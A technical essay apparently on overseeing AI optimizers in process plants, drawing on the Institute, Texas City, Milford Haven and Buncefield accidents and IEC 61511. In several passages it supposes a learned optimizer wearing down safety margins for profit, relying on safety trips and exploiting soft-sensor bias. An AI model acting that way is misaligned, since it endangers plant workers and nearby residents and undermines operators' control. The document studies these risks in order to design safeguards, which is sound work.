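The heater had long been a problem. Operators told investigators that it could reach only about 130 °C, so some of them had learned to bypass the temperature interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short. They opened the feed valve by hand and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This had worked in earlier startups because the vessel already held hot solvent.

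In August 2008 the unit was restarting after a long outage, with a new DCS and a new, empty residue treater. The staff skipped filling the treater with solvent and heating it. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, and a contractor had bypassed the circulation interlock while installing the DCS and left it bypassed. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the feed valve. Upstream faults had kept the methomyl from crystallizing out of the solvent, so the waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of 22%.

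The waste trickled into the vessel for 14 hours. At 6:14 p.m. the circulation pump started, and the operator set the temperature control to automatic. A closed valve kept steam out of the heater, although the instrument showed steam flowing. The temperature rose anyway because the methomyl was decomposing, and the operator took the rise for normal heating. When a high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., the operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on that vessel, and sent two colleagues to check. The vessel burst at 10:33 p.m. One of the two died at the scene and the other 41 days later. The county advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors for over three hours.

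### Who knew about the bypasses

The DCS displayed the bypasses in a colour-coded table on the console, which gave the state of every safety interlock, and the process screens repeated this beside the equipment icons. But the operators had much else to look at. Some equipment needed at least three of the five process screens, and the overview screens they had asked for were not ready. The new system also used different measurement units, so they had taped conversion sheets to the console. Management assumed that their formal training on the same DCS in a neighbouring unit would carry over, and practice on the methomyl console was optional. One operator said of the solvent settings that "we were pretty much guessing".

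Bypassing a safety interlock required a password that the operators did not have. Supervisors commonly left themselves logged in during startups so that operators could get past troublesome interlocks.

| Who | What they knew or assumed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who started the feed | They had bypassed the temperature interlock themselves | Fed a cold, nearly empty vessel, expecting little methomyl so early in the startup |
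| DCS changeover project | Its contractor had bypassed the circulation interlock | Handed over the DCS with the bypass in place |
| Day-shift outside operator | Did not know that the feed had started | Skipped the daily sample from the vessel |
| Management | Did not know that operators bypassed interlocks | Left the decision to start up with the operating team |
| Hazard analysis team, 2005 | Assumed that the interlocks always worked | Asked for no further protection against a runaway reaction |
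| Relief system designers | Assumed that the interlocks would be active | Sized the relief for less than 2% methomyl; the vessel held at least 40% |

The last row matters most for the control structure. The relief system's design depended on the interlocks, so bypassing the interlocks disabled both. An analyst who counted them as two independent barriers on a drawing would have missed this. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses examine the intentional bypassing of safeguards in every scenario.

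The operators had experienced many startups with the solvent slightly too cool, but none with a cold, empty vessel. A learned optimizer's training data can have the same kind of gap.

### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in process plants. The first edition, IEC (2003), already covered most of what went wrong at Institute. A second edition, IEC (2016), has replaced it. The American version, which the Chemical Safety Board cites, recommends keeping the SIS separate from the basic control functions.

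Under the first edition, a plant whose DCS is not built to the standard must keep the DCS independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. The two may still exchange operating information. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four arrangements: air-gapped systems, which have no connection; interfaced systems, which have a simple data link; integrated systems, which share a network but keep separate controllers; and common systems, which run control and safety in the same controller. The Association found that integrated systems were becoming more widespread, while systems with a common controller were still rare.

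One of its reasons for separating the DCS from the SIS is that engineers change the DCS far more often. Frequent retraining of an optimizer strengthens this argument, because a shared controller would make it harder to show that each new model had not changed the safety functions. The first edition also excludes artificial intelligence from general-purpose industrial controllers that a plant wants to use as safety controllers at safety integrity level 2 based on their past service.

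The standard requires the operator's screen to show any SIS status critical to keeping the protection at its rated level. This may include whether a trip has occurred, whether a function is on bypass, and the state of sensors and valves. The requirement is for human operators, so a learned optimizer gets this information only if someone chooses to supply it.

Bypass switches need a key or password, and an alarm or procedure must alert the operator to any bypass. After testing the safety instrumented system (SIS), engineers must return every bypass to its normal position before the hazard is present. This step would have caught the bypassed circulation interlock at Institute.

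The current edition adds a time limit for each bypass and requires compensating measures while the bypass is in place. In a podcast by Kenexis, a safety consultancy that sells software for tracking bypasses, its president Ed Marszal says that designers often allow 72 hours for a repair. They chose that figure so that a device that fails at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday can wait for Monday's day shift. If no other device can do the same job, a person usually has to do it. That person needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do, and needs enough time to do it.

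On the example column, a person would be a poor substitute for the 14 bar trip, since a loss of cooling water can leave only minutes to respond. A better compensating measure would be to run with less steam and at a pressure further from the limit. The learned optimizer chooses both settings, so if only the operator knows about the bypass, the column may keep running as close to its limit as before.

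### Letting status out without letting commands in

A plant can supply this information without giving the optimizer any control over the SIS. On the example column, the SIS would send the DCS three signals over a one-way link: whether the steam trip has acted, whether it is on bypass, and whether the steam shutoff valve is open. The optimizer could read these signals in the DCS but could still write only to the steam and pressure setpoints.

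IEC requires that neither communication with the DCS nor link failure affect the SIS's ability to bring the process to a safe state. Engineers can test this by cutting the link and checking that the SIS still closes the steam valve at 14 bar. They should also try writing to the SIS from the optimizer's account and confirm that nothing changes. If the signals stop arriving, the DCS should suspend the optimizer, because old data could show a trip as available hours after someone bypassed it.

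The DCS should act on the bypass signal through fixed rules, for example by lowering the steam limit and restoring the pressure setpoint to 11 bar. If the trained model received the signal instead, it might learn to run the process close to the limit whenever the trip is available, because doing so is profitable.

Some commands, such as an operator's reset, have to reach the SIS. The standard allows the DCS to write to selected SIS variables if equipment or procedures confirm that the SIS has received the right value. Plants can avoid such writes for bypasses by wiring a key switch, which software cannot turn, directly to the SIS.

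### A trip and a reset on the example column

Suppose a brief loss of cooling water drives the pressure to 14 bar on a hot day, when the condenser can remove at most 6.0 MW. The SIS closes a shutoff valve in the steam line, upstream of the steam loop's control valve. Nobody has connected the trip signal to the DCS or the optimizer.

The steam loop has a setpoint of 10.0 t/h but now measures zero, so within a minute or two it opens the control valve fully, to no effect. With no steam, butane builds up at the bottom of the column and the pressure falls. The optimizer responds to both changes by raising the steam setpoint by 0.2 t/h every five minutes. After 40 minutes and eight writes, it is 11.6 t/h. Meanwhile, the pressure loop closes the cooling-water valve because there is little vapour left to condense.

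The water supply has recovered, so the operator resets the trip. The shutoff valve opens onto a control valve that is already wide open. If that valve passes 16 t/h when fully open (an invented figure), the reboiler suddenly receives 8.9 MW while the condenser has hardly any cooling water. The surge could flood the column or push the pressure back towards 14 bar. The steam loop then partly closes the valve, but the flow settles at 11.6 t/h, which supplies 6.4 MW, still more than the condenser can handle. Even if the optimizer now cuts the steam at every write, it needs four writes to get back to 10.8 t/h.

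The moving limit on steam would have stopped the setpoint at 10.3 t/h. It would not have prevented the surge, because the steam loop opens its valve fully for any setpoint it cannot reach.

Now suppose the DCS receives the trip signal. It immediately switches the steam loop to manual, closes the control valve and suspends the optimizer. While the loop is in manual, its setpoint tracks the measured flow, which has fallen to zero.

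| Time | No trip signal | Trip signal connected |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Loop stays in automatic with a setpoint of 10.0 t/h | Loop goes to manual; optimizer suspended |
| 2 minutes | Control valve fully open | Control valve shut |
| 20 minutes | Setpoint 10.8 t/h | Setpoint zero |
| 40 minutes | Setpoint 11.6 t/h | Setpoint zero |
| Reset | Steam surges to 16 t/h | No steam flows |
| After reset | Flow settles at 11.6 t/h | Operator restores cooling water, then adds steam gradually |

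When the flow reaches about 8 t/h, the operator can return the loop to automatic, then turn the optimizer back on once the column is steady. If the optimizer turned back on automatically at reset, it would take control when its latest measurements all came from a column without steam.

The DCS also needs a fallback in case the trip signal fails. It could suspend the optimizer and close the control valve whenever the valve has been more than 90% open for a minute with no measured flow. The SIS could also block a reset until a switch on the control valve shows that the valve is shut. A fault in that switch might delay a restart or allow one while the valve is open, but it could not prevent a trip.

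### Does an independent SIS make the optimizer safe?

Many process safety engineers would argue that an independent SIS limits the harm from any optimizer. The steam valve closes at 14 bar whether a poor model, a tired operator or a cyberattack caused the high pressure. The SIS works without anyone having to predict what a neural network will do, which is a great advantage because nobody can. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, also emphasizes this independence. He accepts that AI may optimize a hazardous process within limits, but only if it can never change a trip setting or bypass a safeguard.

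However, Koelemij also warns that a manipulated optimizer could wear down a plant's safety margins through small setpoint changes that each look reasonable. An optimizer pursuing profit could do the same without any attacker. The trip would still work, but the column would need it more often. Each occasion on which the process needs the SIS to act is called a demand. To a first approximation,

$$f_H \approx D \times PFD$$

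where $f_H$ is the frequency of the hazardous event, $D$ is the number of demands per year and $PFD$ is the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the SIS does not act when needed. At safety integrity level 2, the PFD is between 0.001 and 0.01.

Suppose the column has 40 pressure disturbances a year, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 bar. The number that reach 14 bar from an operating pressure $P$ is

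$$D = 40\,e^{-(14-P)/0.5}$$

At 11 bar this gives 0.10 demands a year. If the optimizer runs the column at 12 bar so that the condenser can handle more steam, the rate rises to 0.73, about seven times as high. The table uses a PFD of 0.005. Its last two rows add 72 hours a year on bypass, which is 0.8% of the time and so adds more to the chance of failure than the equipment's 0.5%.

| Operation | Hazardous event about once in |
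|---|---|
| 11 bar, no bypass | 2,000 years |
| 12 bar, no bypass | 270 years |
| 12 bar, with 72 hours of bypass a year | 100 years |
| 12 bar, but 11 bar during those 72 hours | 220 years |

All these inputs are invented, but the comparison shows why the bypass signal is useful. Returning to 11 bar for three days a year more than halves the frequency of the hazardous event and reduces production very little.

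The multiplication also assumes that bypasses and demands are unrelated. At Institute they coincided, because operators bypassed the temperature interlock during startups, when the vessel was most likely to be too cold. The bypass might still have looked negligible when averaged over a year.

The formula overstates the risk from the optimizer in two ways. First, every successful trip also tests the SIS, so frequent demands reveal hidden faults sooner. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.005 corresponds to about one hidden failure per century, and such failures cannot cause accidents more often than that, however many demands there are. Second, a good optimizer might reduce the disturbances themselves. If it halved their average size to 0.25 bar, the column at 12 bar would have 0.013 demands a year, far fewer than it had at 11 bar with the original disturbances. But the optimizer cannot prevent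 a cooling-water pump from failing, and the lost margin still increases the risk from that kind of disturbance.

A learned optimizer may also rely on the trips. In its training records, every dangerous rise in pressure ends at about 14 bar because the SIS shuts off the steam. A model trained on these records may predict that the pressure never goes much higher, as if this limit were a property of the column. The prediction fails as soon as someone bypasses the trip. Engineers can avoid this problem by ending each such record at the trip and marking it as a failure.

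The objective can also encourage reliance on trips. Suppose running near the limit raises production by 2%, or 175 hours of output a year, and each trip loses 12 hours of output. If the optimizer counts only production, running near the limit would score better even with 14 trips a year. Its data don't include the accident that might follow a failed trip, so engineers have to penalize demands on the trip system by much more than the lost production.

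The IEC standard supports this concern about demands. The specification for an SIS must state the demand rate its designers assumed, and the plant must monitor the causes of actual demands. A note in the standard advises reviewing changes to the control system or operating conditions in case they affect how often demands occur. Installing a learned optimizer changes both. Designers also may not assume that failures of an ordinary DCS cause demands less often than once in about 11 years, and they may not credit its protective functions, such as the moving steam limit, with reducing risk by a factor of 10 or more.

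An independent SIS is therefore necessary, but its rating holds only for the demand rate its designers assumed. Engineers can check that rate directly. If the column's specification assumes one demand in ten years, the chance of two in a given year is about 0.5%. After a second trip within a year, engineers should widen the optimizer's margin from the limit before turning the optimizer back on.

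## Texas City and Milford Haven: misleading measurements

The example column's 14 bar trip, moving steam limit and optimizer all depend on measurements. When a measurement is wrong, a controller can make a series of reasonable decisions that end in an accident. This happened at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994 and at BP's refinery in Texas City in 2005. People made the decisions in both cases, but a learned optimizer could have received the same data.

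### A level reading that fell as the tower filled

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City restarted a 52-metre distillation tower that splits a hydrocarbon mixture called raffinate into a light and a heavy part. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours with the outlet valve shut. The tower overflowed, and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructs the morning in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

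The tower's level transmitter covered only the bottom 2.7 metres. It sensed how strongly the liquid buoyed up a hanging cylinder. Once the liquid covered the cylinder, more liquid could not raise the reading, but a change in density could still lower it. The CSB found that the submerged transmitter would read 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. In other liquids it would read roughly

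$$\text{reading} \approx \frac{\text{specific gravity}}{0.705} \times 100\%$$

Once the transmitter was submerged, its reading fell as the liquid got hotter and less dense. Cold raffinate, with a specific gravity of 0.67, gives a reading of 95%. At about 150 °C the specific gravity drops to 0.55, which gives 78%. The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid, and technicians didn't normally receive the sheet.

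The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed, because it had done so in earlier startups. The written procedure called for a reading of 50%, but operators usually kept the level much higher because the furnace that heated the liquid would lose its flow and shut down if the level fell too far. This safety margin protected the furnace but brought the tower closer to overfilling.

At 12:42 p.m. the operator began to open the outlet valve. Liquid started to leave at 12:59, and within minutes more was leaving than entering. But the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The tower's contents heated quickly, expanded and began to boil, and at 1:14 liquid spilled into the pipe at the top. The relief valves opened and sent it to a drum with a vent stack open to the air.

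Leveson and Stephanopoulos warn against explaining the Texas City accident as a set of component failures, because that leaves out the management problems that made several components fail together. The CSB's findings support this warning. Leaking isolation valves had kept technicians from repairing the transmitter, a backup alarm and the sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye). The day before the accident, a supervisor stopped the alarm checks because there was no time to finish them. An earlier safety review had cited the transmitter and alarm as reasons why overfilling was not credible, yet the refinery had not listed either as a critical instrument.

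### A valve shown open at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm upset several units at Milford Haven, and operators tried to keep the catalytic cracker running. Liquid flowed into its debutanizer, but the control system showed the outlet valve as open when it was shut. Once the vessel filled, the liquid could leave only through the relief system and the flare line, which broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

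In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also found that the screens gave no overview of the process, maintenance of instruments was inadequate, and staff kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. According to the CSB, the control system did not calculate a mass balance, which compares what enters a vessel with what leaves it, and the operators did not know how to calculate one. HSE recommended overview screens with mass balance summaries where appropriate. At Texas City eleven years later, the flow in and the flow out were still on separate screens.

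| Accident | What operators saw | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Level reading falling from 97% to 78% | The level was dropping normally as the tower warmed | The tower was filling with liquid that was getting hotter and lighter |
| Texas City | Backup high-level alarm silent | The silence confirmed the reading | Worn parts had jammed the alarm |
| Texas City | Pressure rising at 12:41 p.m. | The bottom of the tower was too hot | Rising liquid was compressing trapped nitrogen |
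| Texas City | Vent drum's alarm silent after the pressure spike | Leftover gas was causing the pressure | Liquid was pouring into the drum, and the alarm had probably failed because its float had a hole |
| Milford Haven | Outlet valve shown as open | Liquid was leaving the debutanizer | The valve was shut and the vessel was filling |

### A mass balance for the Texas City tower

The displayed flows were enough to reveal the problem at Texas City. If liquid flows in at $F_{in}$ and out at $F_{out}$, the level in a vessel with cross-section $A$ rises in time $t$ by

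$$\Delta h = \frac{(F_{in} - F_{out})\,t}{A}$$

The feed was 20,000 barrels a day, or 132 m³ per hour. The flow meter at the outlet showed 4,100 barrels a day, or 27 m³ per hour, although almost nothing was leaving. The tower was about 3.8 metres across, so each metre of height held about 11 m³. Even if the outflow reading had been correct, the level should have risen by about 9 metres an hour.

| Time | Level according to the transmitter | Level calculated from the displayed flows | True level |
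|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 2.7 m | 2.7 m (starting point) | About 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 2.6 m | 16 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 2.6 m | 21 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 2.4 m | 29 m | 43 m |

The calculated level is too low because of the false outflow and because the liquid expanded as it warmed. Even so, after only ten minutes it differs from the transmitter's reading by 1.5 metres, the instrument's whole measuring span. Some liquid might have been filling pipes and heat exchangers, but allowing a generous 50 m³ for that would delay a warning only until about 10:30, more than two and a half hours before the overflow.

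A mass balance is good at catching large faults within hours, but it can't replace a level instrument. In the last minutes at Texas City, the level in the tower was still rising while the amount of liquid was falling, because the liquid was expanding. Errors also accumulate, so if the feed meter read 2% too high, the calculated level would drift upward by more than 5 metres a day.

The balance is also poor at checking purity. Suppose the example column's feed contains 24 t/h of butane, and its bottom product flows at 36 t/h and contains 2.0% butane, or about 0.7 t/h. A 2% error in the measured butane feed is about 0.5 t/h, or about two-thirds of the amount the balance is supposed to check.

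| Fault | Would a mass balance reveal it? | What an optimizer might do if nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Level reading stuck or falling while a vessel fills | Yes, usually within an hour | Keep feeding the vessel |
| Valve shown open but shut | Yes, if there is a flow meter downstream | Keep feeding, and perhaps ask for a valve opening that has no effect |
| Flow meter 2% wrong | Only slowly | Misjudge yields and energy use |
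| Thermometer 1 °C too high | No | Misjudge purity and change the steam |
| Estimate of butane too low | Rarely | Cut steam until the product exceeds its limit |

The first row also covers the stuck tank gauge at Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in December 2005.

### What an optimizer would have done with the same data

At Texas City, the outcome would have depended on the optimizer's objective. The level reading never dropped below 78%, so an ordinary level loop set to 50%, as the procedure required, would have opened the outlet valve. It would probably have drained the tower despite the faulty transmitter.

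An optimizer trained on past startups might have done worse. There had been 19 in the previous five years, and operators had departed from the procedure in most of them. It could have learned from the records of those startups that a high reading was normal and that it fell as the tower warmed. The readings on 23 March would then have resembled its training data, and it might have predicted them accurately, in which case a check of prediction accuracy would have given no warning.

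Giving the optimizer both flows as inputs would not guarantee that it compared them. A model could ignore a flow imbalance just as the chiller agent's early networks ignored their own actions. Engineers should therefore program the balance separately. They could also add a simple rule to detect contradictory readings. At Texas City, the control system showed the outlet valve at 0% but a flow of more than 4,000 barrels a day through it. Either the valve was leaking or the meter was wrong, and the operator needed to know which.

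At Milford Haven, the optimizer would have received the same false valve position as the operators. If its training data contained no stuck valves, it would probably have treated the rising level as an ordinary disturbance and adjusted something else. A zero reading from a downstream flow meter would have been better evidence than the valve signal.

### How soft sensors work and go wrong

Both accidents involved quantities that instruments can measure directly. Purity is harder, so plants often use a soft sensor. To build one for butane in the example column's bottom product, engineers would collect laboratory results and match them with the temperature and pressure when each sample was taken. They would then fit a formula or train a neural network to predict the result. A simple version is

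$$\hat{x} = c_0 + c_1 T + c_2 P + b$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the estimated percentage of butane, $T$ the temperature near the bottom, $P$ the pressure and $b$ a correction. The soft sensor can run every minute. The laboratory might analyze a sample every eight hours, and each result $x_{lab}$ updates the correction:

$$b_{new} = b_{old} + \lambda\,(x_{lab} - \hat{x}_{sample})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{sample}$ is the estimate at the time of sampling, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to correct at once. If the estimate was 1.8%, the laboratory measures 2.0%, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, then the correction rises by 0.1 percentage points.

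Delay can make this calculation wrong. Suppose the result arrives three hours later, when the estimate has moved to 1.5%. If the software compares the result with the current estimate, it adds 0.25 points instead of 0.1. The laboratory result can also be too low, because butane evaporates easily and some may escape from the sample bottle before the analysis. The update then makes the estimate too low as well.

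Drift leaves an error even when every sample is perfect. If the estimate drifts by $d$ between samples, the error just before each new sample settles at $d/\lambda$. With a drift of 0.05 points and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, this error is 0.1 points. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce it but copy more of each laboratory error into the estimate.

A change of feed can make the formula itself wrong. The bottom of the column gets hotter when it contains less butane, but also when the rest of the liquid is heavier. If the refinery switches to a heavier feed, the temperature rises and the soft sensor underestimates the butane. The optimizer may then cut the steam.

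These errors are hard to spot in closed loop because the optimizer keeps adjusting the steam to hold the estimate at its target. The operator's screen shows butane steady at 1.8% while the true value drifts. Only the laboratory results show the difference, and an operator may dismiss the first odd result as a bad sample.

### Why a small bias matters more at the limit

Suppose the tank can safely take bottom product with up to 2.0% butane. An operator aims for an estimate of 1.5%, while the optimizer saves steam by aiming for 1.8%. If the soft sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the share of time above the limit is:

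| Bias in the estimate | Operator at 1.5% | Optimizer at 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | 2.3% |
| 0.2 points too low | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.3 points too low | 2.3% | 84% |

The table assumes that the operator also follows the estimate. An operator who leaves the steam alone is even safer, because a drifting soft sensor does not change the product by itself. The optimizer responds to the drift by cutting steam, which leaves extra butane in the tank. Its search also tends to pick settings where the model underestimates cost, as in the chiller plants.

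The operator's margin uses extra steam, but a plant could keep most of the optimizer's saving by adjusting the margin to the strength of the evidence for the estimate. The target might be 1.8% just after a laboratory result has confirmed the estimate, fall gradually to 1.6% if the next result is late, and drop to 1.5% after a change of feed.

### Faulty readings at the chiller plants and a steel mould

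Luo and colleagues found many faults in the data from DeepMind's two chiller plants. Some sensors were stuck on one value, some had readings that jumped suddenly, and others gave physically impossible readings. The engineers recalculated some of the values from other measurements and dropped those they could not repair. They made a checklist of the faults at the first site, which let them check the second site much more quickly.

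Some sensors used different units from the limits written for them, which can disable a limit without any sign of trouble. For example, if an upper limit is 45 °F but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 55 °F reads 12.8, which appears far below the limit.

The agent compensated for the gap between a chiller's sensor and the one in the common pipe, which avoided overcooling the water. But it could not determine which sensor was right. It relied on the one in the pipe because the limit applied to that reading. If the pipe's sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the same behaviour would have made the water 2 °F too warm while every reading stayed within limits.

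The agent's software could fill a short gap in the readings with an earlier value. That is sensible for a building, whose temperature changes slowly. On the example column, a ten-minute-old pressure reading could hide a complete loss of cooling, so the permitted gap should depend on how quickly the hazard develops.

*Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* (Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez, 2025) applies STPA to a steel plant in Algeria. Molten steel flows into a mould, a radioactive detector measures its level, and an ordinary control loop changes the speed at which rollers pull the solidifying steel out. The paper lists 16 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios. A wrong or late level signal causes 12 of the scenarios.

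The list also omits a scenario close to what happened at Texas City, in which the level reading looks normal while the mould overfills. The plant can stop the flow of steel with an emergency closing system, and one unsafe control action is that this system fails to activate when the level is critical. The only scenarios given for this are a power failure and a hardware fault, even though the paper describes only one level detector. The method requires analysts to consider wrong feedback for every command, but they still have to do so each time. Larit and colleagues recommend regular calibration and better sensor placement, and acknowledge that they have not tested their measures.

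### Defences against bad measurements

A DCS can attach a validity flag to each reading, marking it good, bad or uncertain. Flags work well for a broken wire or an impossible value, and the optimizer should never use a reading marked bad. The Texas City transmitter's reading would probably have been marked good, because its electronics worked and 78% was a plausible level. A check for readings stuck at the top of the range might have missed the error too, since the wrong calibration kept the submerged instrument's reading below 100%.

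Voting compares several instruments. With three, the control system can use the middle value, so one bad reading does no harm. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if a tenth of the faults affect all three at once, those shared faults alone make all three wrong 0.1% of the time. Three transmitters calibrated from the same 1975 data sheet would all have shown the same false reading of 78%.

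Instruments that work on different principles are less likely to share a fault. The 43 metres of liquid in the Texas City tower at 12:42 p.m. would have added roughly 2.5 bar to the pressure at the bottom, while the 2.4 metres shown by the transmitter would have added 0.14 bar. Comparing pressures at the top and bottom would have exposed the error, even with cheap gauges.

Tests also have to exercise the part that might fail. Technicians at Texas City often tested the vent drum's alarm by pushing its float up with a rod. The alarm sounded, but the test could not reveal that the float had a hole and would not rise with the liquid. Raising the liquid level in the alarm's chamber, as the manufacturer recommended, would have shown this. The equivalent test for a soft sensor is to compare its estimates with samples that were not used to build or correct it.

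When a check fails, the DCS can suspend the optimizer automatically. Suppose laboratory results normally differ from the butane estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the DCS suspends the optimizer at a difference of 0.3. With three samples a day, this would cause about three needless suspensions a year. Requiring two bad results in a row would nearly eliminate them, but would let a real fault continue for another eight hours. A plant could widen the margin after the first bad result and suspend the optimizer after the second.

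Freezing the last settings can be as dangerous as it was in the English batch reactor. At Texas City, it would have kept the feed running into a tower with its outlet shut. A failed level check there should have stopped the feed and the furnace. On the example column, a failed butane check should raise the steam until the estimate is back at 1.5%, provided the condenser can take the extra heat. Otherwise, the DCS should prompt the operator to cut the feed.

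The DCS should take these steps without waiting for a reply, because operators may miss a message that the optimizer has stopped. At Milford Haven, that message would have appeared among 275 alarms.

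## Buncefield and the NAMUR request check: control from outside the plant

At Texas City, the operators could have caught the false level reading by checking it against the flows on their screens. Nine months later, staff at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had a stuck gauge and no flow reading to check it against, because people elsewhere controlled the pipeline filling the tank. A plant could end up in a similar position if a vendor runs its optimizer from outside.

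### The flow into Tank 912

At 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005, petrol from a refinery in Essex began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 m³. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck. The tank's three alarms used the same reading, so none could sound, and the supervisors relied on alarms to know when to act. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it did not work. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6:01, probably when a firewater pump started. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, the regulators who investigated and prosecuted the case.

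The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it, never found the cause. The high-level switch had a test lever that a padlock was supposed to keep horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made this clear. Motherwell's staff seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so the lever could drop and disable the switch.

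A mass balance could have exposed the stuck gauge. At 550 m³ per hour, half an hour of filling adds 275 m³, nearly 5% of the tank's capacity, so an unchanged reading would have stood out. But the supervisors had no flow reading for this pipeline. They controlled only one of the three pipelines feeding the depot. For historical reasons, people elsewhere controlled the other two, the UKOP lines, and the supervisors could not see whether these were running or how fast.

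Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the line feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 m³ per hour, and the supervisors did not know. A supervisor who thought a tank had 1,100 m³ of room left would expect it to fill in two hours at the lower rate, but it would fill in 73 minutes at the higher one.

Stopping the flow was also difficult. If the high-level switch failed, someone had to phone another terminal or use a manual call point on a neighbouring company's site. The supervisors' screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that. Staff understood that the UKOP lines had priority, because the depot's operator might have to pay a penalty for slowing them.

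| Who | What they controlled | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Board of Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, the depot's legal operator | Money for staff and safety improvements | That parts of its safety report, which a contractor had written, did not match practice |
| Total, whose employees ran the depot | Procedures and engineering support | How often the gauge stuck |
| Depot supervisors | One pipeline and the filling of tanks | The flow in the UKOP lines |
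| UKOP pipeline controllers, elsewhere | The flow in those lines | Probably that a tank was too full, unless somebody phoned |
| Motherwell | Installing the switch and maintaining the gauge | What the padlock was for |
| TAV | The design of the switch | That this tank needed it only for high levels |

The supervisors had to keep the tank from overflowing, but they did not control the flow into it. The company with the legal duty to prevent an accident had no employees, and its board met twice a year.

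### When a vendor runs the optimizer

Suppose the example column's optimizer runs on the vendor's cloud servers, and the vendor's engineers watch the model, retrain it and take calls when something looks odd. Specialists who look after many columns may recognize a fault that would occur at any one plant once in ten years, and they can fix it on all of them.

The plant is also better protected than the depot was, because a DCS can reject a setpoint, whereas the supervisors at Buncefield had no quick way to refuse fuel. But this protection depends on the limits still suiting the column and on someone being able to take over, and both depend on information that now has to pass between two companies.

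| What crosses the boundary | Direction | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, loop modes, setpoints in force | Plant to vendor | Values arrive late, go missing or change units |
| Setpoints | Vendor to plant | Old or repeated values arrive |
| Model updates | Vendor to plant | The plant has not approved the new version |
| Alarms | Both ways | Each side expects the other to respond |
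| Support calls | Both ways | The person who answers cannot stop the optimizer |

If the model runs in the cloud, an update to it may never cross the plant's boundary. The only change visible at the plant would be in the setpoints.

### Delayed messages

A connection that fails completely is fairly easy to handle. If no valid setpoint arrives for, say, ten minutes, the DCS switches the column to MPC or to fixed setpoints that suit the current cooling, rather than holding the last setpoint it received.

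A partial failure is harder to handle. Suppose measurements still reach the vendor, but setpoints stop reaching the plant for 40 minutes. The steam setpoint stays at 10.0 t/h. The optimizer calculates that more steam would increase profit, so it raises its request by 0.2 t/h every five minutes, and a message server stores the eight requests. When the connection recovers, all eight arrive within a second. The column's step limit applies to each write separately, and each request is 0.2 t/h above the one before, so they all pass. The setpoint jumps from 10.0 to 11.6 t/h. At that rate, the steam supplies 6.4 MW to a condenser that can remove 6.0 MW on a hot day.

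The moving limit would stop the jump at 10.3 t/h, but a plant with only the fixed 12 t/h clamp would have no protection. The DCS should therefore apply the step limit to each five-minute period rather than to each write, and discard any setpoint more than five minutes old.

### Changes that the other side does not know about

Suppose the vendor raises the target for butane in the bottom product from 1.8% to 1.9% for all its customers with similar columns, to deliver more savings. With the same soft-sensor error as before, the product would be above the tank's 2.0% limit 16% of the time, up from 2.3%. At first, staff notice only that the plant is using less steam. When about one laboratory sample in six comes back above the limit, they will probably suspect the soft sensor or the column, because as far as they know the optimizer hasn't changed.

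One remedy is to tag every setpoint with a version number that covers both the optimizer's model and its settings. The DCS would then reject setpoints from any version that the plant's named approver has not released. This could delay an urgent fix, but the vendor can suspend the optimizer while the plant reviews the fix.

The plant can also cause trouble by changing something without telling the vendor. Suppose it diverts a tenth of the column's cooling water to another unit for a week, through a branch downstream of the flow meter. The condenser's capacity falls from 6.0 to 5.4 MW, but the meter still shows the full flow. The vendor's model and the moving limit both use that meter, so the optimizer can still set the steam to 10.3 t/h. That much steam supplies 5.7 MW, about 0.3 MW more than the condenser can remove.

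An email to the vendor might sit unread over a weekend, so it would be safer for the plant's change form to include a question about whether the optimizer or its limits use any equipment or measurement affected by the change. If the answer is yes, the plant lowers the steam limit or suspends the optimizer before opening the branch, and restores normal operation only after the vendor has confirmed that the model can handle the change. Confirmation matters because information can fail to reach the people who need it, as happened with TAV's knowledge of the padlock.

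### How NE 178 checks a setpoint request

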